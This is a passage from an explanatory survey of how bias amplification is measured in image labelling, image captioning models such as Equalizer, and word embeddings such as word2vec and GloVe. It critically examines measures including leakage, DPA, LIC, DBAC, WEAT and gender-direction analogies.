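| Directional | −0.023 | 0.060 |
| Leakage | 0.037 | 0.027 |
| Multi-attribute | 0.151 | 0.561 |
| Predictability (DPA) | −0.015 | 0.809 |

For the ordinary pictures, two measures show dampening, two show amplification and one shows neither. The measures use different scales, so only their signs and direction of change can be compared, and the multi-attribute measure can't be negative. Covering the person should make objects influence predicted gender more, and a separate analysis of which pixels the network relied on confirmed that it did. Leakage nevertheless fell, which is less surprising given that it has no version for measuring the task's influence on predicted gender.

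When the researchers balanced the 12 objects by gender, the 2017 and directional measures were exactly zero however much of the person was covered, because both start from an existing association in the labels and balanced labels have none. DPA rose from 0.023 to 0.104 as the network came to rely on objects that were not labeled in this set, such as skis and ski poles.

DPA did best in these tests, but Tokas and colleagues describe cases where it is the wrong choice. If an employer hires 50 of 200 male applicants and 25 of 100 female applicants, both groups have a 25% success rate. The data are therefore unbiased under the directional measure, but DPA classes them as biased because the counts are unequal. DPA also gives only one total for each direction, so it can't show whether bias was amplified for a single activity such as cooking. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair,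 Tokas and Kerner, 2025) points out that none of these measures transfers easily to full sentences, where "he has a ball" and "he does not have a ball" contain the same gender and object.

### Skewed output and unequal errors

Some papers use "bias amplification" for a different problem, in which a model makes more mistakes about one group than about another. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024), for example, compares the gap in prediction error between two groups when one model is trained on both with the gap when each group has its own model, and defines amplification as the ratio of the two. A model could have a high ratio without giving either group a larger share of any predicted outcome.

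Amplification and unequal accuracy both come from a model's errors, but either can occur without the other. The share of a group that a model labels as cooking equals the share who are cooking, plus the share it wrongly labels as cooking, minus the share who are cooking but whom it misses. Suppose women are shown cooking more often than men, and a model wrongly adds "cooking" to 5% of all pictures of women and wrongly drops it from 5% of all pictures of men. The model is 95% accurate for both groups, but it widens the gap between them by 10 points. If it instead makes no mistakes about men, but wrongly adds "cooking" to 10% of pictures of women and drops it from another 10%, it is 100% accurate for men and 80% accurate for women, and the gap doesn't change. *BRIDGE the Gap* applies a similar breakdown to automated scoring, where amplification arises when undeserved high scores go mostly to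 native speakers and undeserved low scores go mostly to English learners.

One error-based standard does rule out amplification from gender to task. If a model catches the same fraction $r$ of real cooks among women and men, and wrongly labels the same fraction $f$ of non-cooks in both groups, then

$$\text{gap in the output}=(r-f)\times\text{gap in the data}$$

Since $r-f$ can't exceed 1, the output gap can't be larger than the gap in the data. With $r=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, the output gap is a fifth smaller than the data gap. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, argue for this standard, known as equalized odds, as a way to avoid amplifying disparities, but only if the recorded data are accurate. They measure amplification against the trait that matters, such as whether a person reoffends, which arrest records may misstate.

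Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model amplifies bias. Suppose 75% of the women in a set of pictures are painting. A model that labels 65% of them as painting and one that labels 85% as painting can both be 90% accurate. If the data associate painting with women, the first model weakens that association and the second strengthens it.

### Questions to ask of a reported figure

A measure of amplification should compare a model with the data it learned from. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* uses the leakage method on imSitu and reports amplification of 8.7 points for a network trained on imSitu and 7.1 points for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet and not on imSitu. The 7.1 points show that CLIP's answers reveal more about gender than imSitu's labels do after random errors have made the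 labels as inaccurate as CLIP's answers. But CLIP can't have amplified a bias in imSitu, because it didn't learn from imSitu. Even when a model is compared with its own training data, the test pictures may have a different mix from the training pictures. Hall and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing predictions with the correct labels for the same test pictures.

It also matters whether the change is in the gender the model assigns, in the activities or objects it reports, or only in how easily another program can guess gender from its scores. To interpret the first two, a reader needs the base rate. If 60% of umbrella carriers are men, men are overrepresented among them in a collection that is half men, but underrepresented in one that is three quarters men.

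An average amplification score should be reported with the signed result for each activity, because large shifts in opposite directions can cancel out and leave an average near zero. Its margin of error should account for both the variation between training runs and the choice of test pictures, because five runs scored on the same few pictures may agree closely and all be wrong by the same amount.

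## Captions: which gendered words the model writes

The models in the cooking study picked labels from fixed lists, but a captioning model writes a sentence about a picture, such as "a man riding a wave on a surfboard". It can avoid gender by writing "person" or "surfer". If it writes a gendered word, that word can affect the rest of the sentence.

### How a model writes a caption

The captioning models of the late 2010s typically have two parts. An image-recognition network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a language network starts from these numbers and writes the sentence one word at a time. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability

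$$p(w_t \mid w_0, \ldots, w_{t-1}, I)$$

where $I$ is the picture, $w_t$ the next word, and $w_0, \ldots, w_{t-1}$ the sentence so far, beginning with a start marker. During training, the earlier words come from a human caption, and the penalty at each step is $-\log p$ of the word that the human wrote next. On a new picture, the network has only its own earlier words to build on.

MS-COCO has far more pictures of men than of women, so if a caption begins with "a", the next word is more likely to be "man" than "woman" before the model takes the picture into account. The person's appearance and surroundings, such as a snowboard or a kitchen, then shift these probabilities. If the person is tiny in the picture or wrapped up in ski clothes, the surroundings and the word patterns in the training captions may determine the word. Once the model has written "man", phrases that often follow "man"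 in the training captions also become more likely.

The human captions contain guesses about gender, as the labels do. Burns and colleagues give the example of a snowboarder described as a man although nothing visible shows the person's gender, and *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) describes a similar case.

### Snowboards, motorcycles and umbrellas

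In 2018 Burns and colleagues tested captioning on the MS-COCO pictures labelled "man" or "woman" in the cooking study, which had about three pictures of men for each picture of a woman. They took a captioning model already trained on all of MS-COCO and trained it further on this subset. They counted a caption as wrong only if it used a word for the other gender, so "person" was never an error.

This baseline model described women as men in 34.1% of cases and men as women in 4.2%. The overall error was only 12.8% because most of the pictures show men. These rates imply that the model exaggerated the male majority in the data, writing roughly 26 female captions for every 100 male ones, while the pictures showed about 40 women for every 100 men.

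The researchers also looked at particular objects. For test pictures of a person with a motorcycle, 40% of the human captions used a male word, compared with 81% of the model's. For pictures of a person with an umbrella, 40% of the human captions used a female word, compared with 64% of the model's.

The percentages in these two pairs are shares of all captions that mention a person, including those that say "person" or "rider", so some of the apparent amplification for motorcycles and umbrellas could come from the model using fewer neutral words than people do. If people write "man" for 40 of 100 motorcyclists, "woman" for 10 and a neutral word for 50, a model that writes "man" for 80 and "woman" for 20 has doubled the share of captions that say "man". But "man" makes up 80% of the gendered words in both cases, so the bias score is the same.

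The baseline model kept the association between women and kitchens almost exactly as it was in the human captions. Its captions for kitchen pictures had only 59 women for every 100 men, compared with 95 in the human captions, but it wrote too few women everywhere. Overall, it had about 26 women for every 100 men, compared with about 40 in the human captions. In both sets, the ratio of women to men was about 2.3 times as high in kitchen pictures as overall.

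### The Equalizer model

Burns and colleagues wanted a model that would base gendered words on the person's appearance when it was visible and avoid guessing gender when it wasn't. They trained their model, Equalizer, with two penalties in addition to the usual one.

For the first, they covered the person in each training picture with a patch of average colour. Nothing appropriate is then left to show gender, so "man" and "woman" should be equally likely. Wherever the human caption has one of these words, the penalty is

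$$\left|\,p(\text{woman}) - p(\text{man})\,\right|$$

The Appearance Confusion Loss adds a penalty of 0.5 when a model gives "man" a probability of 0.6 and "woman" a probability of 0.1 for a covered snowboarder.

The second, the Confident Loss, applies to the uncovered picture. If the human caption says "woman", the penalty is

$$\frac{p(\text{man})}{p(\text{woman}) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With probabilities of 0.5 for "woman", 0.2 for "man" and 0.3 for "person", it comes to 0.4. With 0.25, 0.1 and 0.65 it is still 0.4, so the model can favour "person" without paying for it. The total penalty is the ordinary one, plus ten times the first addition, plus the second.

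The researchers compared Equalizer with two simpler remedies. One trained on equal numbers of women and men, and the other multiplied the ordinary penalty on "man" and "woman" by ten.

| Model | Women called men | Women, neutral word | Men called women | Men, neutral word | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34.1% | 19.6% | 4.2% | 20.7% | 12.83% |
| Equal numbers | 33.8% | 18.5% | 4.4% | 19.7% | 12.85% |
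| Heavier penalty | 29.8% | 9.6% | 7.0% | 5.2% | 13.56% |
| Equalizer | 13.0% | 29.6% | 4.6% | 36.4% | 7.02% |

Equalizer nearly halved the overall error. Only part of the improvement comes from writing "person" more often. When the baseline used a gendered word for a woman, it was wrong about 42% of the time, compared with about 18% for Equalizer. For men, the same figure rose slightly, from 5% to 7%, and the share of men whom the model correctly called men fell from 75% to 59%. On a test set with 500 pictures of each gender, where mistakes about women count for more, the error fell from 19.3% to 8.1%.

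Both additions contributed. The error was 7.57% with only the Confident Loss and 9.62% with only the Appearance Confusion Loss. But the full model missed its target on covered test pictures, writing about two male captions for every female one.

### Why equal numbers did not help

Training on as many women as men did not reduce the error. Burns and colleagues suggest that this balancing equalizes the number of women and men but not how often each is paired with a particular object. If most umbrellas in the data appear with women, repeating the pictures of women does not change that. Balancing every pairing would be very hard, because captions use thousands of words.

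The balanced model may also have stayed skewed because every model in the comparison, including this one, started from a model already trained for a million rounds on the full, unbalanced MS-COCO. The balanced pictures were used only in the last 500,000 rounds. The experiment therefore shows that balancing late in training didn't work, but not that a model trained only on balanced pictures would be just as skewed.

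Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, also found that equal numbers helped little. They built a test set of 500 women and 500 men in which each kind of object appeared about equally often with each gender, so a model could no longer do well by guessing gender from the objects. The captioning models they tested had an average gender error of 7.7% on the ordinary test pictures and 12.1% on the new set. On the new set, the models described women as men in 16.7% of cases and men as women in 7.7%.

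They take the rise from 7.7% to 12.1% as a sign of how much the ordinary test misses. Part of the rise comes from the new set containing more women, about whom the models make more mistakes. Even if the error rate for each gender had stayed the same, going from one woman per three men to equal numbers would have raised the average by about two points, roughly half the increase.

The usual measures of caption quality compare a model's words with those of human captions, and they barely penalize these mistakes. One model scored well on these measures while describing 26.8% of the women as men. Training aimed directly at a higher quality score increased the error for women in three of the four models trained this way, by an average of 5.1 points. Writing "man" for "woman" in a ten-word caption gets only one word wrong, so a model can gain more by getting the other nine right.

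### Which part of the picture matters

A model can get the gender in a caption right by relying on something other than the person, such as a laptop on the desk. Burns and colleagues checked for this by finding the part of each picture that most affected the word "man" or "woman". In one test they divided the picture into a ten-by-ten grid, blanked out one square at a time and recorded how far the probability of the word fell. In the other they used Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal signals to find the regions of the picture that influenced the word. They counted a hit if the most influential point lay on the person.

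For the word "man", the most influential point fell on the person in 40.4% of pictures for the baseline and 51.1% for Equalizer when measured with the blanking method. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 34.3% and 45.2%. A point picked at random would score below 20% by either method. Equalizer relied on the person more, but its most influential point was outside the person in about half of the pictures. Some of these misses may be artefacts, because the grids are coarse and a distant skier might fill only a corner of one square.

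When the influential point was not on a person, it was often on an object that fit the pattern in the data. Umbrellas, benches and suitcases came up more often for women, and trucks, couches and pizza came up more often for men.

### Gender in the rest of the sentence

Counting "man" and "woman" misses how the other words in a caption vary with gender. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, adapted the leakage test to cover those words. They replaced every gendered word with the same placeholder, so that "a woman in a white dress holding an umbrella" loses only "woman", and trained a program to predict the person's gender from the remaining words. They did this for a model's captions and, separately, for human captions of the same pictures.

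Their measure, LIC, also accounts for the program's confidence. Each correct guess scores the program's confidence in that guess, and each wrong guess scores zero. LIC is the average score over all captions, multiplied by 100. Blind guessing gives an LIC of 25, because it is right half the time with a confidence of one half. As with leakage, amplification is the LIC for the model's captions minus the LIC for the human ones.

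People use a richer vocabulary than the models do, which could distort the comparison. The researchers therefore blanked out any word in the human captions that the model never used.

Human captions scored 38 to 40 and the captions of nine models scored 43 to 51, so by this measure all nine models amplified bias, by 3.7 to 11.8 points. Equalizer amplified it most, by 11.8 points, compared with 7.2 for its baseline. The remedy cut the share of wrong genders from 12.9% to 7.7% but added 4.6 points of amplification in the rest of the sentence. Hirota and colleagues think that a model pushed to choose a gender then adds words associated with that gender, even if the things they name are not in the picture.

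The size of the effect depends on the program that does the guessing. With BERT, a language model trained on a large body of text and then adjusted to this task, the lowest score dropped from 3.7 to −0.8 and the next lowest from 5.1 to 0.3. Both BERT scores are within the variation between runs, so it is too strong to say that all models amplify bias. Equalizer had the highest score with every program tested.

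The researchers then asked how much of the bias came from the picture. They covered the person and the object most closely tied to gender, and had two models caption the rest. One model's score fell from 44.4 to 37.2 and the other's from 48.5 to 39.0, both still far above 25. The researchers conclude that the language side of the model produces much of the bias. That doesn't quite follow, because human captions of the uncovered pictures also score about 39. A ski slope is still recognisable when part of the picture is covered, and an accurate description of it gives a clue to gender in data where most skiers are men.

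### Two directions in a caption

LIC doesn't show whether a model wrote "woman" because it detected a knife or "knife" because it had written "woman". Nair and colleagues built DBAC to measure the two effects separately. To measure how gender influences objects, they hide the gendered words and train a program to guess the gender. To measure how objects influence gender, they hide the object words and train a program to guess the object. They then adjust the program's accuracy for how common the words and labels are. As in DPA, the score is the adjusted accuracy for the model's captions minus that for the human ones, divided by the sum of the two.

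They also replace any word in the human captions that the model never uses with the nearest word it does use, so "seat" becomes "chair". LIC blanks out such words instead, which can make "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" identical and remove the clue the test is meant to detect.

Eight models appear in both studies. DBAC scores are multiplied by 100 here, and positive numbers mean amplification.

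| Model | Wrong gender | LIC | DBAC, object to gender | DBAC, gender to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 14.3% | 3.7 | 27.4 | −43.7 |
| SAT | 7.3% | 5.1 | 7.6 | −30.1 |
| FC | 10.1% | 8.6 | 6.5 | −39.4 |
| Att2in | 4.1% | 7.6 | −5.9 | −40.1 |
| UpDown | 3.7% | 9.0 | 11.7 | −41.8 |
| Transformer | 3.6% | 8.7 | 12.2 | −36.6 |
| OSCAR | 1.4% | 9.2 | 11.2 | −40.0 |
| Equalizer | 7.7% | 11.8 | 25.5 | −8.9 |

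NIC amplifies bias the least when measured by LIC, but the most when measured by DBAC's object-to-gender score. OSCAR almost never gets the gender wrong, yet the other words in its captions reveal gender more than those in human captions do.

Nair and colleagues tested 13 models. Ten were trained on MS-COCO captions, and eight of those amplified the influence of objects on gender. The other three, including LLaVA, were not trained on these captions, so their scores can't show amplification. A masking test supports the object-to-gender half of the measure. As the researchers hid more of the person from BLIP, its object-to-gender score rose from 10 to 33, while LIC showed no such rise.

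The gender-to-object scores are harder to accept. They are negative for all 13 models, although LIC, which also predicts gender with the same words hidden, shows amplification in most of them. The adjustment may explain the conflict, because it multiplies the program's accuracy by how often the object words occur in the captions. If a model names objects half as often as people do, and gender is equally easy to predict, its score is (0.5 − 1) / (0.5 + 1), or −33 on the table's scale. Scores of −30 to −44 could therefore reflect little more than that the models name objects less often than people do. Equalizer's −8.9 is well above the others, which is at least consistent with the LIC result that the remedy strengthened the influence of gender on the rest of the sentence.

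### "His" and "her" in newer models

Newer vision-language models take both pictures and text as input and can answer questions as well as write captions. *VISOGENDER* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) tests which pronouns these models use. It contains 690 pictures of people in 23 occupations, with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. A captioning model gets a picture and an unfinished phrase such as "the doctor and", and the test compares the model's probabilities for "his" and "her" as the next word.

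When a picture showed one person, the captioning models BLIP-2 and GIT chose the right pronoun 92% and 96% of the time and did slightly better on women. When it showed a man and a woman, the models had to identify which one was, for example, the doctor, and accuracy fell to 60% and 48%. GIT leaned strongly towards "her" in these pictures and was right for about 72% of the women and 25% of the men. BLIP-2 tended to do better on men in occupations where few American workers are women, such as engineering.

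*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) uses these pictures to study the effect of examples in the prompt. Users often show a model a few pictures with finished captions before asking for a new caption, and the model follows the pattern without any further training. The researchers gave six openly available models up to eight examples, showing only men, only women, equal numbers of each or a random selection. They subtracted the error rate for women from the error rate for men, so a negative number means a higher error rate for women.

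With no examples, the models differed widely on pronouns and hardly at all on captions.

| Model | Pronoun, one person | Pronoun, two people | MS-COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | −2.9 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −27.5 | −45.4 | −0.1 |
| Idefics3 | −1.5 | −8.1 | −1.7 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 13.0 | 35.9 | −0.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | −4.4 | −3.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.9 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

For the 2018 baseline, the same subtraction gives about −30 on captions. The two tests use different selections of pictures, but that alone can't explain a drop from 30 points to under 2. These newer models rarely call a woman a man in an ordinary caption. The pronoun test is harder because the model must choose between "his" and "her", whereas in a caption it can write "person".

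When the examples showed only one gender, the models used that gender's pronouns more often. After eight examples showing only women, MiniCPM's one-person score rose from −27.5 to 27.2. On the two-person pictures, Qwen-VL got the pronoun wrong for 85.5% of women after examples showing only men, and for 9.7% after examples showing only women. The effect on captions was tiny, changing the error for women on the MS-COCO pictures by at most 1.5 points. It disappeared when the models answered questions that didn't call for a gendered word.

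Choosing examples that resemble the new picture, a common way to improve captions, did not remove the skew. The pool of MS-COCO examples had twice as many men as women, and the selected examples kept this imbalance. With them, Phi-3.5-vision's captions scored about −2.3, at least as skewed as the −1.9 they scored with examples showing only men.

None of these pronoun results measures amplification in the strict sense, because both studies compare the pronouns with a balanced set of labelled pictures rather than with the models' training data. Examples showing only men can't reveal amplification either, because no output can be more than 100% male.

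In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) compared models' gendered words with those in the training data. They hid the gendered words in captions, so that "a woman walking her dog" lost both "woman" and "her", and had three families of models fill them in. They scored the answers with the directional measure, then measured amplification again after training the models further on tasks such as answering questions about pictures. How much a model amplified bias before this further training was unrelated to how much it did so afterwards, so testing a general-purpose model may be little help in predicting bias in the products developers build on it.

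### Video

The cooking result came from still photographs and role labels, with no sentences or pronouns. Accounts of bias amplification sometimes misdescribe it as a finding about video captions.

The nearest evidence from video comes from *FIBER* (Castro, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which removed one phrase from a caption of each of 28,000 YouTube clips, each about ten seconds long, and trained models to fill the gap. The best model's most common mistake was to write "man" where the answer was "women". This mistake favours the gender that was more common in the data, where male words made up 10.9% of the missing phrases and female words 6.2%. Patterns in the text, rather than the video, could explain much of this, since a model given only the text filled 54.5% of the test gaps correctly, compared with 56.2% for the best model that also used the video.

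Castro and colleagues don't report how often their model made the opposite mistake, or how many male and female phrases it wrote in total, so their results can't show whether the model amplified the skew. Nobody seems to have measured amplification on YouCook2 or MSR-VTT, two standard collections of captioned video, so the evidence on captions comes from still images.

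## Word embeddings: what the occupational analogies show

The wording of a caption depends partly on which words appeared together in the training sentences, and word embeddings depend only on that kind of evidence. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns it from the words that appear near that word in a corpus, a large body of text.

The most famous result about word embeddings is the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". It often comes up in discussions of amplification, but an analogy alone shows only that the embeddings contain an association between gender and an occupation, not that the association is stronger than it is in the training data.

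### How word2vec learns from neighbouring words

Much of the research used word2vec, a method that researchers at Google published in 2013. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* describes its skip-gram version, which goes through a text word by word and tries to predict the words within a few places on either side. In "the nurse checked the chart", it would try to predict "checked" and "chart" from "nurse".

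Picking the right neighbour out of a vocabulary of millions would be very slow. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes a shortcut called negative sampling. The program takes a real pair from the text, such as "nurse" and "chart", and a few false pairs in which a randomly drawn word, such as "gravel", replaces "chart". Each word has two vectors, or lists of numbers, one for its use as the central word and one for its use as a neighbour. The program scores a pair by taking the inner product of the central word's vector and the neighbour's vector, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. It then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the real pair scores higher and the false pairs score lower. The vector for a word's use as the central word becomes its embedding.

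Two words can have similar vectors even if they never appear together. "Nurse" and "midwife" both occur near "patient" and "ward", so training moves their vectors in the same direction. GloVe, another common method, starts from a table of how often words occur near each other and produces similar results. Both methods give each word a single vector, typically 300 numbers long, which stays the same in every sentence.

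### Analogies as arithmetic

Researchers usually compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\vec u,\vec v)=\frac{\vec u\cdot\vec v}{\|\vec u\|\,\|\vec v\|}$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

To complete "man is to king as woman is to …", a program takes the vector for "king", subtracts "man", adds "woman" and looks for the word closest to the result. In a made-up embedding with two numbers per word, the first might be higher for more female words and the second for more royal ones. Suppose "man" is (2, 1), "woman" is (3, 1), "king" is (2, 5) and "queen" is (3.1, 4.9). Then

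$$(2,5)-(2,1)+(3,1)=(3,5)$$

and the word at the smallest angle to (3, 5) is "queen".

The analogy arithmetic works because the difference between "woman" and "man" points in roughly the same direction as the difference between "queen" and "king", even though no single number in a real embedding stands for gender.

### A gender direction in Google News

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a public word2vec embedding of 3 million words and phrases from Google News articles. They kept 26,377 of these, all common and in lower case.

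To find out how the embedding represents gender, the researchers took ten pairs of words, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences weren't parallel, partly because some words have more than one use ("man" is also a verb, as in "man the station"). But using principal component analysis, a standard technique, the researchers found one direction that accounted for most of the variation among the differences, which they called the gender direction. A word's position along it measures how strongly the embedding associates the word with women or men.

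For 327 occupations, the average cosine with this direction was 0.08, ignoring the sign. Two random directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05, so the typical occupation leaned only modestly. On the axis between "she" and "he", the occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian and socialite, and those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher and captain. Ten American crowd workers also rated each occupation as stereotypically female, male or neutral. The rank correlation between their ratings and the embedding was 0.51, where 1 would mean identical order. A GloVe embedding trained on web pages ordered the occupations much as the news embedding did, with a correlation of 0.81.

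The team also wanted analogies that nobody had chosen in advance. Their program scored every pair of words $x$ and $y$ by how closely the difference between them matched the difference between "she" and "he":

$$S(x,y)=\begin{cases}\cos(\overrightarrow{\text{she}}-\overrightarrow{\text{he}},\;\vec x-\vec y) & \text{if } \|\vec x-\vec y\|\le\delta\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the limit $\delta$ set to 1, the two words can be at most 60 degrees apart, because all the vectors have length 1. Without such a limit, the best partner for almost any word would be "her", because "her" is so strongly female.

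Ten crowd workers then judged each of the 150 highest-scoring she–he pairs. For 72 pairs, such as queen–king and convent–monastery, at least five workers rated the pair as appropriate. For 29 pairs, or about a fifth, at least five rated it as stereotyped, such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon.

Bolukbasi and colleagues repeatedly warn about the bias amplification that can occur when other software uses embeddings. They imagine someone searching for computer science students at a university where two students' pages differ only in the names John and Mary. If the embedding places computing terms closer to male names, the search engine could rank John's page above Mary's. The paper doesn't compare the strength of any association in the embedding with its strength in the news articles.

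### Why "doctor" could not be the answer

*Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) details a flaw in the analogies. The usual code for solving them excludes the three input words from the possible answers, so it can't return "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", whatever the vectors are.

Suppose the second number in the two-number example now stands for medicine, with "doctor" at (2, 4) and "nurse" at (4.5, 4). "Doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" gives (3, 4), which is 10.3 degrees from "doctor" and 11.5 degrees from "nurse". The closest word is "doctor", but the program excludes it and returns "nurse".

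Nissim and colleagues changed the code to allow the input words and ran some well-known queries on the Google News embedding.

| Query | Input words forbidden | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The answer for "woman" in the first row is a kind of doctor who treats women. The well-known answer "nurse" comes from the analogy that uses "he" and "she" instead of "man" and "woman".

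Bolukbasi and colleagues state the exclusion of input words in an appendix, and several earlier papers state it too, but Nissim and colleagues think few people know about it, especially outside the field. The exclusion exists because allowing the input words makes the search much less accurate. On a standard set of analogies with known answers, accuracy falls from 74% to 21%, mostly because the program returns the second word, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". So if a search that allows input words returns "doctor", that doesn't prove the embedding is neutral, because a search that can't get from "king" to "queen" would also miss a good deal of bias.

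The pair-scoring rule is less open to cherry-picking because it doesn't require anyone to choose a question, but its results depend on its settings. Nissim and colleagues adapted it to complete the analogy "man is to doctor as woman is to ...". With the original settings, which include a vocabulary of the 50,000 most common words, it returns "midwife". It returns "nurse" when the vocabulary is cut to 10,000 words and "gynecologist" when it is expanded to 100,000. With the original vocabulary and a limit of 0.8, it returns "doctors". The analogy in the paper's title came from the ordinary arithmetic and could not have come from this rule, since "computer programmer" isn't among the 50,000 most common entries.

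People also choose which queries to run and which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues describe the first version of a paper on racial bias, in which the researchers accidentally ran their query backwards but, by looking down the list of answers, still found an analogy that seemed to support their case.

These problems undermine the famous single analogies as evidence of bias, but not the gender direction, which involves no search and no forbidden answers. In the made-up example, "nurse" lies much further towards "woman" than "doctor" does (4.5 against 2), and a measurement along the gender direction would show that difference whichever word the search returned. The objections apply in part to the 29 stereotyped pairs. Nobody picked them by hand, but the rule can't pair a word with itself, and other settings would have produced other pairs. Nissim and colleagues themselves hold that embeddings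 do encode human biases.

### Association tests and employment figures

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, avoided analogies altogether. They adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which measures how quickly people pair up concepts, and replaced reaction times with cosines. The association of a word $w$ with women rather than men is

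$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)$$

where $A$ is a list of female words, such as "she" and "daughter", and $B$ a matching list of male ones. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares the average of such scores for two groups of words, such as science words and arts words, and divides the gap by the spread of the scores.

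"Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases" (2017) tested GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. Male names were more strongly associated with career words, relative to family words, than female names were, with an effect size of 1.81 out of a maximum of 2. Words for mathematics were more strongly associated with male terms than words for the arts were (1.06), and so were words for science (1.24). Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect, but the researchers caution that their figures aren't comparable with those from studies of people, because the "subjects" here are words.

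*Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases* (2017) scored 50 occupations by how strongly their word embeddings were associated with female rather than male words. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) made the same kind of comparison for earlier decades and found that the associations shifted along with women's share of the jobs.

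These correlations are strong, but they don't show whether the embeddings amplify bias. Suppose women make up 20%, 50% and 80% of the workers in three occupations. Scores of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 would correlate perfectly with those shares, and so would scores ten times as large, because correlation doesn't measure the size of the scores. The correlations also compare the scores with the workforce, but measuring amplification requires comparing them with the training text.

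Caliskan and colleagues do write that embeddings "substantially amplify" the signal in raw word counts. By this they mean that the pattern becomes easier to detect, as small pilot studies on other associations had suggested. Later work found less of an advantage. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, measured gender in Wikipedia by simple counting:

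$$\text{bias}(w)=\log\frac{p(w\mid A)}{p(w\mid B)}$$

Here $p(w\mid A)$ is the chance of finding the word $w$ near a female word, and $p(w\mid B)$ is the chance of finding it near a male one. A given female word is about 3.7 times as likely as a given male word to have "nurse" nearby. Across occupations, the counts correlated with American employment at 0.69, and the correlation was 0.71 for both word2vec and GloVe vectors trained on the same text.

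Cosine measures also depend on how often a word appears, regardless of its context. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) shuffled all the words of Wikipedia into random order five times and trained new embeddings on each version. Each word kept its frequency but lost its context, so no occupation could have a real association with either gender. Common words still scored as male on average with both word2vec and GloVe, and the effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. This is probably because male words are more common than female ones. "He" appears 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million times. The counting measure showed only a slight male lean, about the same at every frequency.

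Comparing cosine scores with counts could show "amplification" in common words even where the text contains no association. The zero point of a gender score is especially suspect, because in Bolukbasi and colleagues' embedding even the word "male" lies on the female side of the gender direction, though less far out than "female".

WEAT has a further weakness when the word lists are short. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) shows that with one word in each list, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the underlying differences. In its example, "door" is significantly more male than "curtain" when the gendered words are "masculine" and "feminine", but significantly more female when they are "man" and "woman".

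How closely an embedding's gender associations match employment data also depends on the measure used. Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, scored 104 occupations in a word2vec embedding and compared the scores with the 2010 American census. Caliskan and colleagues' method gave a rank correlation of 0.51, while Bolukbasi and colleagues' gender direction gave 0.05. The gender direction is a real feature of the embedding, but it seems to be a poor guide to who does which job. Bommasani and Liang suspect that principal component analysis causes the low correlation, because the measures that used it did badly and those that took simple averages mostly did well.

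### Are the vectors more gendered than the text?

Ethayarajh and colleagues tackled this directly. They relied on an earlier mathematical result about word2vec with negative sampling. If the vectors could fit the text perfectly, the inner product of a word's vector and a neighbour's vector would equal, up to a constant, the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(x,w)=\log\frac{p(x,w)}{p(x)\,p(w)}$$

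Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero when two words occur near each other as often as chance would predict, and positive when they do so more often. In practice, word vectors can't match these values perfectly, because 300 numbers per word are too few to record how every word relates to every other. Any systematic gap between the vectors and the counts is therefore something the embedding has added or lost.

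Their measure is the relational inner product association, or RIPA. For a pair such as "man" and "woman", they subtract one vector from the other, scale the difference to length 1 and take its inner product with the vector of the word they want to test. Under a perfect fit, and with some further assumptions about the geometry, the answer would be

$$k\,\log\frac{p(w\mid\text{man})}{p(w\mid\text{woman})},\qquad k=\frac{1}{\sqrt{-\text{csPMI}(\text{man},\text{woman})-1}}$$

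where csPMI is the PMI of "man" and "woman" plus the logarithm of how often they occur together. The factor $k$ depends only on the gendered pair and is the same for every word under test.

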